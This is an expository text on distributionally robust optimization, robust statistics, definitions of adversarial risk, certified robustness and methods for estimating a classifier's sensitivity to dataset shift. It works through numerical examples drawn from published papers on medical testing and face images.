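In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) describe DRO as a blend of two older methods. Stochastic programming minimises the average loss under one distribution, which the user has to know. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome in a range, which can make it too cautious. DRO keeps the probabilities but lets them vary. Herbert Scarf pioneered it in 1958 by studying how much a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

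Scarf's set is a moment set, which contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, or values close to them. Such sets are often easy to compute with, but they include some odd distributions. In the simple example, where the classes have means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1, the boundary at 1 classifies 84.1 percent of points correctly. If we know only the means and standard deviations, its worst-case accuracy is 50 percent. For example, half of class 0 could be at −1 and half at exactly 1, which the rule assigns to class 1. Collecting more data doesn't remove this distribution from the set, which contains it even when the mean and variance are known exactly.

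Most recent work instead uses the set of all distributions within some distance of the training data, so that the set can shrink as the sample grows. With a divergence such as KL, the adversary can change how often each observed case occurs but can't create new ones. Blanchet and colleagues describe the effect on gradient descent, which improves a rule in small steps. Each step finds the worst weights for the current rule, which are higher for examples with high losses, and then improves the rule on the reweighted data. If a rule does badly on a minority group, that group gains weight, so the method can protect minorities without data on who belongs to them.

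With a transport distance, the adversary moves the cases themselves and pays for the distance. For some common losses, the worst case has a simple formula. Suppose a line with weights w predicts a number, and the adversary can move the inputs by a root-mean-square distance of up to √δ. The worst mean squared error is then

(√MSE + √δ·‖w‖)²

If the root-mean-square error is 1, the slope is 2 and √δ is 0.1, the worst-case mean squared error is 1.44. The adversary shifts each input in the direction that increases its error, and a slope of 2 doubles the effect of the shift. Protecting against the adversary therefore means keeping the weights small, which statisticians already did to prevent overfitting. If the adversary is limited by the largest change in any one measurement, ‖w‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimising the worst-case error gives a version of the LASSO, a popular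 method that sets many weights to zero.

Other sets are defined by comparing the averages of many functions under two distributions. The maximum mean discrepancy, for instance, is the largest difference between the two averages of any function in a chosen family of smooth functions. Different families give different sets, including some of those above.

Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on whether the limit applies to each input's movement or to the average movement. In the simple example, an attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 lowers accuracy from 0.841 to 0.691. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.5 on average lowers it to 0.26, by moving only the correctly classified inputs within about 1.65 of the boundary and pushing them across it.

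### Why DRO and robust statistics give opposite advice

The term "distributional robustness" comes from robust statistics, where, according to Kuhn and colleagues, Huber coined it in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) now addresses a different problem, and Blanchet and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of events.

DRO is a min–max method, because it minimises the worst case over shifts that may follow the decision. Robust statistics can be more optimistic because the contamination has already happened, which leads to a min–min method. If R is a set of plausible clean distributions, the problem becomes

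min over w, min over Q in R, of E_Q[ℓ(w, x)]

For example, suppose 95 readings are 0 and five are 10, and we want the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. Both methods allow any reweighting that gives no reading more than twice its usual weight, so the tens can make up anything from 0 to 10 percent of the data. The pessimistic estimate is 1, based on a share of 10 percent, and the optimistic estimate is 0, based on a share of zero.

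| Method | Weight on the tens | Estimate | Error if the tens were faults | Error if the tens become twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–min | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary average | 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| Min–max | 10% | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Each method performs best in the situation it was designed for. Five faulty sensors and five members of a small group can produce the same readings, so telling the two situations apart requires finding out where the tens came from.

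The conflict also appears in established methods such as AdaBoost, which gives more weight to the examples it misclassifies. Blanchet and colleagues note that AdaBoost can be derived as a form of DRO with a divergence set. This is consistent with the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which a single outlier harmed AdaBoost faster than it harmed logistic regression or the support vector machine.

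The conflict is less sharp for transport sets when the loss grows no faster than in proportion to the distance, as the logistic loss does. DRO then adds a penalty on large weights, and such penalties also limit how much one training example can influence the weights. With squared loss and a limit on the average distance, however, the worst-case loss is infinite. Moving a tiny share of the cases very far raises the average distance only in proportion to how far they move, but raises the loss with the square of that distance. A few extreme readings distort an ordinary average in much the same way.

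### Correcting the data and preparing for a shift

*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns the min–min idea into a practical method. While fitting the model, the method moves suspicious points back towards the rest of the data, subject to a limit on the total transport cost. This cost grows more slowly than the distance moved, for example with its square root. Moving one point by 9 then has a cost of 3, while moving nine points by 1 each has a total cost of 9, so the method moves a few distant points a long way. With a squared cost, the totals would be 81 and 9, so the method would move all the points a little and the outliers would remain outliers.

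The method was tested on option prices. Each price implies a level of future volatility, and analysts fit a surface to these levels across strike prices and expiry dates. The new method's surfaces were 30.4 percent smoother than those of the baseline methods, and their average percentage error was 6.3 percent lower. The lower error is better evidence than the smoothness, since a method can produce a smooth surface by ignoring real detail.

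Correcting outliers in this way doesn't prepare a rule for a later shift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) addresses both outliers and shift. In its model, an adversary inspects the clean training sample and replaces a share ε of it with arbitrary points. The learner must then find the rule with the lowest worst-case loss over a transport set centred on the clean distribution, which the learner never observes.

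Li and colleagues propose two checks for any combined method. If the distribution cannot shift, the method should reduce to ordinary robust learning, and if there are no outliers, it should reduce to ordinary distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Many earlier methods fail at least one of these checks. Some enlarge the uncertainty set around the contaminated data to try to include the clean distribution. Li and colleagues object that this treats faults in the training data as if they were faults in the future data, and that its guarantees can get worse as the number of measurements grows.

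The paper's method handles the two problems separately. It first rewrites the worst-case loss as the average loss plus a penalty on the weights, which removes the adversary from the calculation. The resulting expression depends on the inputs through weighted averages, which the algorithm estimates with a robust method instead of computing directly. The error in the worst-case loss is at most proportional to √ε, so four times as much contamination doubles the bound. For a given spread of the data and size of the best weights, the bound doesn't grow with the number of measurements, although the required sample size does.

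The guarantee covers linear predictors with convex losses of limited slope, such as logistic regression, but not neural networks or 0–1 loss. It also relies on the clean distribution being the right starting point. If the tens in the example were a real group, removing them would be a mistake that allowing for reweighting afterward couldn't correct, because any reweighting of the remaining zeros still gives an estimate of 0.

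### Three versions of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker who can change each input slightly will cause an error. Researchers disagree about what counts as an error. Let h(x) be the classifier's decision, c(x) the true class, and x′ the altered input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three conditions for a successful attack:

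- h(x′) ≠ h(x): the prediction changes
- h(x′) ≠ c(x): the prediction differs from the true class of the original input
- h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the prediction differs from the true class of the altered input

The three conditions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and the attack is too small to change the true class. Both assumptions usually seem safe for a clear photograph and a barely visible change, but they can fail in other cases.

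To see how the versions differ, we need a problem where each input has a definite true class, unlike the problem with overlapping normal classes. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the true class changes at exactly 5, and the attacker can move each input by up to 0.5.

| Classifier's boundary | Ordinary error | Prediction changes | Wrong for original input | Wrong for altered input |
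|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 5.2 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% |

The perfect classifier, with its boundary at 5, has an adversarial risk of 10 percent under the first two definitions, because it correctly changes its decision when the attacker moves an input past 5. Its risk is zero under the third definition, which Diochnos and colleagues prefer for this reason. They also point out that proofs of a conflict between accuracy and robustness, such as the one by Tsipras and colleagues, use the second definition.

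The third definition has drawbacks too. Moving the boundary from 5 to 5.0001 raises the risk from 0 to about 10 percent, because the attacker can push all the nearby inputs into the tiny stretch that the classifier gets wrong. The definition also requires the true class of every altered input, which nobody has for a large set of images. Researchers therefore usually compute the risk with the second definition, as the earlier calculations for the simple example did.

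The choice of definition can matter even more in problems with many inputs. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer yes exactly when every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule has five bits on its list, and a learner's rule has the same five plus 45 unnecessary ones. On random inputs, an attacker has to flip about 25 bits on average to change the learner's prediction. To reach an input that the learner's rule gets wrong, the attacker almost always needs to flip only the zeros among the five shared bits, about 2.5 on average. The learner's rule is therefore about ten times as robust under the first definition as under the third.

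A proven limit on robustness applies to every classifier whose inputs are n random bits. If the classifier is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits of each input can cause errors on half of them. For inputs of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips.

This is because random strings differ very little in their number of ones. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The errors are hardest to reach if they are all at one extreme, such as the strings with more than 5,116 ones, which make up about 1 percent of the total. Even then, flipping 117 zeros turns a typical string, with 5,000 ones, into an error. Photographs aren't random bits, so the theorem doesn't give a limit for image classifiers.

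### Classifiers that ignore changes that matter

A classifier can also be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to an image that alter its true class but not the classifier's decision. In one of their MNIST examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly stable classifier still classifies it as a 3.

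The automatic method for producing such images starts with a digit, finds the most similar digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and changes the first towards the second. Other images were changed by hand. People then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method succeeded for 37 percent of images and the manual one for 88 percent.

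One tested classifier was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct digit for 87 percent of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with the human labels on 60 percent of the images altered by the automatic method and 12 percent of those altered by hand, the latter being about as good as guessing. The guarantee was correct, but it ensured that the classifier kept the original image's label even when people saw a different digit in the altered image.

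There were only 100 altered images for each type of automatic attack, but even classifiers trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 per pixel were more vulnerable to these images than undefended classifiers.

A measure of distance would solve the problem if it made every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by comparing it with a labelled example of each class.

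This also weakens the argument by Yang and colleagues that real images of different classes are far apart. They measured distances between images in a dataset, but an altered image need not be in any dataset. A 3 can be far from every 5 in the dataset and still differ by only a few pixels from an image that people would read as a 5.

### Do attacks on inputs amount to changes in the parameters?

Al Makdah and colleagues claim that manipulating the observations amounts to changing θ, and this works well with a single boundary. Moving every input by r towards the boundary has the same effect as moving each class mean by r towards it, and no attack that moves inputs by at most r does more damage.

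The equivalence fails for the means when there are two boundaries. Rule 1 chooses class 1 for inputs between 3.65 and 18.78, and rule 2 chooses it between 1.83 and 20.60. A shift in the class-0 mean moves class-0 inputs into a rule's interval at one end and out of it at the other, so the effects partly cancel. An attacker who controls each input can move class-0 inputs into the interval and class-1 inputs out of it at both ends. The table gives the initial loss of accuracy per unit of movement, calculated from the normal densities at the boundaries.

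| Change | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class-0 mean rises | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Class-1 mean falls | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Both means move | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Attacker moves each input | 0.046 | 0.034 |

The attack's effect is also larger than the sensitivity S, which is 0.033 for rule 1 and 0.020 for rule 2. Rule 2 is less vulnerable than rule 1 by 26 percent when measured by the attack and by 40 percent when measured by S.

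If the standard deviations can change as well as the means, some shift in the parameters matches the attack. For rule 1 and an attack of size r, class 1's mean has to fall by 0.29r and its standard deviation has to rise by 0.53r, while class 0's mean has to rise by 1.48r and its standard deviation has to fall by 1.19r. When r is 1, both the attack and this shift reduce accuracy to 0.739. The match is possible only because each class has two parameters and there are two boundaries to match, so with more boundaries there would generally be no such shift. The required shift also depends on the rule. For rule 2, class 0's mean would have to rise by 1.20r and its standard deviation would have to fall by 0.96r.

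The claim by Al Makdah and colleagues is most useful when a classifier's decision boundary is nearly flat, because one direction of attack then works for many inputs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that for a linear classifier, under mild conditions on the data, a successful attack on one input will very probably work on others of the same class. Applying the same change to every input in a class shifts the class mean. If the best direction of attack differs between inputs, no shift in the mean can reproduce the attack.

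Derivatives with respect to the parameters can also fail to reveal the weakness that an attacker exploits. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes small images of either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel in the vertical class is brighter by a small amount a, and every pixel in the horizontal class is darker by the same amount. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by total brightness, without detecting the direction of the line.

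With 25 pixels and *a* = 0.01, a change of total length 0.05 is enough to fool this classifier, although the line has a brightness of about 1. Yet the derivative of the classifier's accuracy with respect to *a* is zero, because the accuracy stays at 100% as long as *a* is positive.

### Average distances and random noise

Fawzi and colleagues define robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. This distance is 5.6 for rule 1 and 6.2 for rule 2. The definition doesn't use the true classes, so misclassified inputs that are far from the boundary increase a rule's robustness. As with S, a rule that gives every input the same class would be perfectly robust.

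They compare this with robustness to random noise, which they define as the average length of the largest random change that rarely alters the prediction. For linear classifiers, robustness to random noise is larger by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of measurements. An attacker moves straight towards the boundary, while a random change of the same length is spread over all d directions and moves only about 1/√d as far towards it. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. The difference disappears in the examples with a single numerical input.

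Sutton and colleagues tested neural networks that distinguish two classes of photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. For the typical pair of classes, accuracy on test images was 95.8 percent, but a small attack could change the decision for 90 percent of the images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, with lengths up to a chosen multiple of the successful attack's length.

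| Maximum length relative to the attack | Vulnerable test images misclassified at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

Testing with random noise would therefore have missed nearly all of these weaknesses. Training with random noise lowered accuracy considerably without making the networks much less vulnerable. The figure in the last row is higher than a flat boundary can explain. With 3,072 measurements, even 2,000 tries at ten times the length would cross a flat boundary for fewer than one image in 10,000. So the real boundaries probably curve around the images, unless the attack algorithm often missed much smaller attacks.

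### Certified radius

An attack algorithm can prove that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is safe. A certified radius is a distance around a single input within which the prediction provably doesn't change. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attacks of size up to r when we judge predictions by the original labels.

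With one known boundary, the largest possible radius is the distance to it. In the simple example, 69.1 percent of inputs are classified correctly and are at least 0.5 from the boundary, so accuracy under the strongest attack of that size is also 69.1 percent. For a neural network, nobody can list all the boundaries, so the certified accuracy is usually lower than the true accuracy under attack.

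Some methods obtain certificates from random noise. Suppose we add normal noise with standard deviation s to each measurement of an input that is a distance D from a flat boundary. The share of noisy copies that stay on the original side is Φ(D/s). If this share is p, we can recover the distance as

D = s·Φ⁻¹(p)

This is compatible with the finding that random noise rarely reveals a weakness, because the noise here is much larger. If s equals D, 15.9 percent of the copies cross the boundary, and with 3,072 measurements the noise is about 55 times as long as the smallest successful attack. That much noise can hide the content of a photograph. Sutton and colleagues warn that with less noise, the number of copies needed to see even one change of class can grow exponentially with the number of measurements.

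### Average accuracy under corruptions

A corruption test applies changes to a classifier's inputs that might occur without an attacker, such as noise, blur or fog. It averages the classifier's accuracy over several strengths of each change, so the result depends on which corruptions and strengths the tester includes.

Random measurement noise shows how much the strength of a corruption matters. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation n to the inputs keeps both classes normal and raises each variance by n², so this corruption changes the distribution's parameters.

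| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy of rule 1 | Accuracy of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.789 | 0.777 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.766 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 0.704 | 0.713 |

Rule 1 does better when averaged over noise levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 (0.760 against 0.757), but rule 2 does better when averaged over levels of 3, 4 and 5 (0.734 against 0.729).

### Naturally shifted test sets

Researchers can also collect a second test set from another place, period or population and compare accuracy on the two sets. The differences between the sets are real, so this test avoids the implausible worst cases of DRO. But several things usually change at once, by amounts nobody has measured, so the result is hard to apply to a third population. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show how much of the drop is regret and how much comes from the new data being harder to classify.

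Retraining a classifier on the new data fits it to the new distribution but may not restore its robustness to attacks. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered images in ways that left their content recognisable, such as smoothing digits or increasing the contrast of photographs, then trained and tested new networks on each altered set. Networks with ordinary training had about the same accuracy on clean images across the sets, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack varied widely.

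They explain this with inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. If the class depends on whether the first measurement exceeds one half, an attacker who can change every measurement by 0.05 can cause errors on 10 percent of inputs. A one-to-one rearrangement of the inputs can make the class depend on the sum of the measurements instead. The best classifier is still perfect, but with 3,072 measurements the same attacker can now cause errors on at least 97 percent of inputs, because small changes to all the measurements add up to a large change in their sum.

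Rearranging the inputs and the rule together changes the distances between inputs, which adversarial risk depends on. Parameter sensitivity doesn't have this problem, provided that θ keeps its meaning, because every case gets the same decision as before and accuracy therefore depends on θ in the same way.

How images are recorded can have the same effect. Ding and colleagues trained a network with guaranteed robustness on MNIST digits after rounding every pixel to black or white. Its guaranteed error under attack was 3.0 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for the same method on the original grey images. Rounding makes attacks much easier to defend against, because a classifier that rounds the pixels again can undo any change smaller than 0.5.

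## How is the sensitivity of a trained model estimated from data?

In the examples so far, we could write down the density of each class and differentiate accuracy exactly. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, text or medical records, but many foreseeable changes affect only a small part of the distribution. For instance, a hospital may start ordering more blood tests while its patients and the effect of their illnesses on the results stay the same. To estimate how this would affect a classifier, we only have to model how doctors decide whom to test. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, develop this idea into a general method that uses only data from before the change.

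### Modelling only the part that may change

In the simplest example, a classifier predicts whether a patient is sick from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test and, if so, from the result. Half of the patients are sick. Doctors test 73 percent of the sick and 27 percent of the healthy. The results are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0.5 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy. The classifier predicts that untested patients are healthy. Because being tested is a sign of illness, it predicts that tested patients are healthy only if their result is below about −1. The classifier is correct for 75 percent of patients.

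In this example, the data distribution is a product of three parts: the frequency of illness, the probability that an ill or healthy patient is tested, and the distribution of results among tested patients. The user chooses which parts may change and models only those. Here, only the probability of a test may change.

Each part that may change has to belong to a conditional exponential family, which means that it has the form

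P(W | Z) = g(W)·exp(η(Z)ᵀT(W) − h(η(Z)))

W is the variable whose distribution may change, and Z contains the variables that W depends on. In this example, W is whether the doctor orders a test and Z is whether the patient is sick. T(W) is a summary of W, g is a fixed function, and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. The natural parameter η(Z) can depend on Z in any way. Normal, Poisson and gamma distributions have the required form, and so does every distribution of a yes-or-no variable, with η as the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

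A shift adds a function of δ to η(Z), where δ is a short list of numbers and δ = 0 leaves the distribution unchanged. In the example, the log-odds of testing are 1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy, and the user can add a separate number to each. The distributions for all allowed values of δ form a parametric robustness set. The aim is to find the highest expected loss under any distribution in this set, usually with a limit λ on the Euclidean length of δ.

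Thams and colleagues justify the log-odds scale by comparing the effect of adding 0.1 to probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.6. The addition makes the first event about a thousand times as common but changes the second only modestly. Equal steps in log-odds are easier to compare. Log-odds are still a choice of units, though, and both the worst shift and S depend on that choice. The method also allows any single quadratic limit on δ, so a user could scale the shifts by Fisher information or by how much the parameters have varied in the past.

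### Reweighting the existing cases

One way to estimate the loss after a shift is to count each existing case more or less often. If P_δ is the shifted distribution, then

E_δ[ℓ] = E[w·ℓ], where w = P_δ/P

The parts that don't change cancel in this ratio, so we don't need the density of the test results. Suppose the log-odds of testing fall by 1 for everyone. Doctors then test 50 percent of the sick instead of 73 percent, so each tested sick patient gets a weight of 0.50/0.73, or 0.68, and each untested one gets 0.50/0.27, or 1.86. The average loss with these weights estimates the loss at a hospital that tests less.

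This estimate is exact with the right conditional distribution and unlimited data, but with limited data its reliability depends on the size of the weights. In the example, no weight can exceed 3.7, no matter how much testing falls, because at least 27 percent of each group is untested to begin with. If doctors left only one sick patient in a thousand untested, a few patients could receive weights of several hundred and dominate the estimate.

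The problem is worse for continuous variables. If the mean of a normal variable shifts by δ standard deviations, the average squared weight is exp(δ²). By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 cases then carry as much information as about 3,700 unweighted cases when δ is 1, about 180 when δ is 2, and only one when δ is 3. In simulations by Thams and colleagues, using a version of the testing example that includes age, the reweighted estimates stayed close to the truth when the testing rate changed but became very erratic when the mean age changed.

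### Approximating the loss without weights

Thams and colleagues therefore propose a second-order approximation around δ = 0:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀG + ½δᵀHδ

If δ is added directly to the natural parameter of one conditional distribution, the gradient G and the matrix of second derivatives H are

G = E[Cov(ℓ, T(W) | Z)]

H = E[Cov(ℓ, εεᵀ | Z)], where ε = T(W) − E[T(W) | Z]

ε is the score for δ, so G is the covariance of loss and score defined earlier, calculated among cases with the same Z and then averaged. H measures whether the loss tends to be higher when W is unusually far from its expected value in either direction. If several conditional distributions can change, H also has entries for pairs of changes that occur together.

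In the example, the classifier misclassifies 7 percent of the sick patients who are tested and all of those who aren't, so raising the log-odds of testing the sick lowers the error rate, initially by 0.092 per unit. It misclassifies 69 percent of the healthy patients who are tested and none of those who aren't, so raising the log-odds of testing the healthy increases the error rate, initially by 0.068 per unit. If the distribution parameters are these two log-odds, S is the larger derivative in absolute value, 0.092.

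To estimate G from data, an analyst trains one model to predict the loss from Z and another to predict T(W) from Z. The estimate of G is the average, over all cases, of the product of the two models' residuals. The estimate of H is the same average with the T(W) residual squared. The analyst needs the classifier's loss on each case but not the classifier itself.

The table shows how accurate the approximation is when the log-odds of testing change by the same amount for everyone. The figures are calculated from the normal formulas.

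| Change in log-odds | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Accuracy predicted from G alone | Accuracy predicted from G and H | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 62% | 18% | 0.736 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 0.724 | 0.687 | 0.692 |
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.609 |
| −4 | 5% | 1% | 0.653 | 0.063 | 0.520 |

The two derivatives with respect to the log-odds partly cancel when testing falls for everyone, so using G alone underestimates the loss of accuracy. Adding H corrects this for small shifts. For large shifts, the predicted accuracy keeps curving downwards, while the real accuracy levels off near 0.5, its value when nobody is tested.

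Thams and colleagues prove that the approximation error is at most half the squared length of δ times the largest change in curvature between the original distribution and the shifted one. For δ = −2, this bound is 0.20, while the actual error is 0.056. Calculating the bound requires the curvature under the shifted distributions, which is about as hard to estimate as the loss itself. The bound is useful for understanding when the method works, but it rarely gives a usable margin of error.

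The approximation has this error, but its estimates vary much less from sample to sample than those from reweighting. Thams and colleagues compare the two estimators for the mean of a normal variable after a shift of δ standard deviations. Both are right on average in this case. With n cases and δ = 1, the variance is 12.6/n for reweighting and 9.75/n for the approximation. When δ is 3, the variances are about 300,000/n and 350/n.

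The approximation also makes it easier to find the worst shift. The exact loss can have several peaks as δ varies, and a search may stop at the wrong one. The approximation is quadratic in δ, so efficient algorithms can find its highest value within a limit on the length of δ, even if it isn't concave. In the example, if the changes for the sick and the healthy may differ and λ is 1, the worst shift under the approximation lowers testing of the sick to 54 percent and raises testing of the healthy to 39 percent. The predicted accuracy is 0.615, and the actual accuracy is 0.618.

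### An experiment with images of faces

To test the method on images, Thams and colleagues needed to know a classifier's true accuracy after each shift, so they trained an image generator on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "bald" and "smiling", and used it to make artificial faces with chosen attributes. For the classifier, they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images, on 12,000 of these faces to label each one male or female.

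Eight attributes could shift: age, glasses, baldness, moustache, smiling, lipstick, open mouth and narrow eyes. The probability of each attribute except age depended on other attributes, such as age and gender, and could shift separately for each combination of their values. This gave 31 log-odds in all, including one for age. The distribution of images given the attributes stayed the same, so there was no need to model pixels. The researchers drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images, searched each one for the worst shift with both estimators, and generated new images from the shifted distribution to measure the real accuracy.

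With λ at 2, the shifts found with the second-order approximation lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.2 percent to an average of 87.4 percent. The approximation had predicted 86.3 percent. The shifts found with the reweighting estimator lowered accuracy to an average of 88.9 percent, but the estimator had predicted 82.1 percent. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 validation sets and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting.

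In a typical result, the shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7 to 10.9 percent, and lowered the share of young men who were bald from 38 to 21 percent and the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92 to 87 percent. This shift reduced the classifier's performance more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. The classifier evidently relied on baldness and lipstick to recognise gender.

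The researchers also tried larger shifts. "Approximation" and "reweighting" in the table refer to the two estimators.

| Average accuracy | λ = 2 | λ = 6 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift found by approximation, actual | 0.874 | 0.736 | 0.648 |
| Same shift, predicted by approximation | 0.863 | 0.711 | 0.466 |
| Same shift, predicted by reweighting | 0.863 | 0.715 | 0.625 |
| Shift found by reweighting, actual | 0.889 | 0.746 | 0.596 |
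| Same shift, predicted by reweighting | 0.821 | 0.463 | 0.130 |

Reweighting predicted accuracy well for shifts found with the approximation, but badly for shifts found by reweighting itself. A search over many shifts favours those whose estimated loss is too high by chance, and reweighting estimates contain more chance error than the approximation does. The most reliable procedure was to find the shift with the approximation and then predict its effect by reweighting. All eight attributes are binary, which suits reweighting, so this advice may not apply to continuous attributes.

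Rare groups probably cause some of the chance error. Only about 12 of the 1,000 images in a validation set show bald older women, the group with the largest change in log-odds in the typical result. If the classifier misjudged 30 percent of such images, the error rate measured on 12 of them would have a standard error of 13 percentage points.

The experiment tests the estimators fairly, but it is an easy test of the assumptions because the artificial images followed the assumed structure exactly and the generator changed only the attributes. Real photographs from a new source may also differ in lighting, cameras and many other ways.

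### The worst subpopulation

Thams and colleagues adapted their testing example from Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, who don't restrict a shift to a formula. Their user chooses mutable variables W, whose distribution may change, and immutable variables Z, whose distribution may not. The method looks for the part of the data, making up a chosen share c, on which the model does worst:

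R = max over h of E[h(W, Z)·μ(W, Z)]/c, with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = c

Here μ is the expected loss given W and Z, and h, between 0 and 1, is the share of cases with those values that the subpopulation includes. The condition on h keeps the distribution of Z unchanged. Without restrictions of this kind, the result under 0–1 loss would again depend only on the error rate, because the worst cases would be the classifier's mistakes.

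One model predicts the loss from W and Z, and another estimates, for each value of Z, the threshold that the predicted loss exceeds in only a share c of cases. The cases above that threshold form the worst subpopulation. Flexible machine-learning models can bias the result, so Subbaswamy and colleagues correct it using the difference between actual and predicted losses on data not used to train the two models. They prove that the corrected estimate approaches the true value at the usual rate, with the error halving when the sample size quadruples.

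One study applied this method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. The analysis allowed test ordering to change but held demographics and disease status fixed. The hospital ordered the test for 11 percent of patients, while a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, ordered it for 23 percent. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39 percent of cases also had an ordering rate of 23 percent. The model's real accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimated accuracy on those cases and well within the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval.

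This comparison with a real hospital is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it is only one comparison, and real shifts needn't be as bad as the worst case. Accuracy is also a poor measure of missed cases here, because only 2.1 percent of patients had sepsis. The evaluation sample of 10,000 patients included about 210 with sepsis, and its worst tenth included about 21. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that small subpopulations need large samples, and that models that smooth over a small region of high loss can underestimate the worst case.

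Thams and colleagues object that a worst-case subpopulation can imply an absurd shift even when its share of the population sounds moderate. In their testing example, 27 percent of the sick are untested and 27 percent of the healthy are tested. The worst fifth of the population can therefore consist entirely of untested sick patients and tested healthy ones, which would mean that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The classifier's accuracy is then about 16 percent. The shift is still strange for the worst half, where doctors test 54 percent of the healthy and 46 percent of the sick, and accuracy is 53 percent.

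With a parametric set, a user can rule out such cases step by step. Thams and colleagues begin with no limits on δ and get the same absurd policy, with 16 percent accuracy. They then allow the log-odds for the sick and the healthy to move apart by at most 1, and the worst policy becomes testing nobody, which gives 50 percent accuracy. Finally, they require the log-odds to change equally for both groups and the overall testing rate to fall by no more than 20 percentage points, which raises the worst accuracy to 69 percent.

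The rise from 16 to 69 percent comes entirely from the user's judgement about what is plausible. Relying on that judgement is reasonable if the user knows how hospitals order tests, but it also lets a developer narrow the set until the result looks good. A worst-case accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the limits that produced it. Thams and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and a worst subpopulation can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to include in a formula.

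The choice between models also depends on the limits on the shift. In the version of the example that includes age, testing policy doesn't affect a model that predicts illness from age alone. But a model that also uses the tests has a lower worst-case loss as long as the log-odds of testing change by no more than 1.5, so the age-only model would be preferable only if testing changed more than that.

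### When the modelled shift is not the real one

Both approaches can give a precise answer about the wrong shift. Suppose an analyst expects testing in the example to fall from 50 to 30 percent of patients but forgets that doctors test the sick more often. The analyst gives every tested patient a weight of 0.6 and every untested patient a weight of 1.4, and predicts an accuracy of 0.741. If the log-odds of being tested fall equally for sick and healthy patients, the actual accuracy is 0.688. The weights also reduce the share of sick patients from 50 to 41 percent, although ordering fewer tests does not change how many patients are sick.

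An analyst may also model one relevant variable but overlook another. If the average test result of sick patients falls from 0.5 to 0 because the laboratory changes its equipment, accuracy falls by 3.4 percentage points even if testing rates stay the same. An estimate based only on testing rates would miss this drop. Reweighting also cannot describe situations that never occurred in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events happen that never happen in an emergency department.

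*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2026) tries to create the missing cases with a generative model. The model shows what a patient's chest X-ray or mammogram might have looked like with a different scanner or recorded sex, while largely preserving the anatomy. The paper tested classifiers with three designs on these images. The results matched the direction and relative size of real performance changes much better than tests that only alter brightness or contrast. Those simpler tests can make a classifier seem more robust than it is.

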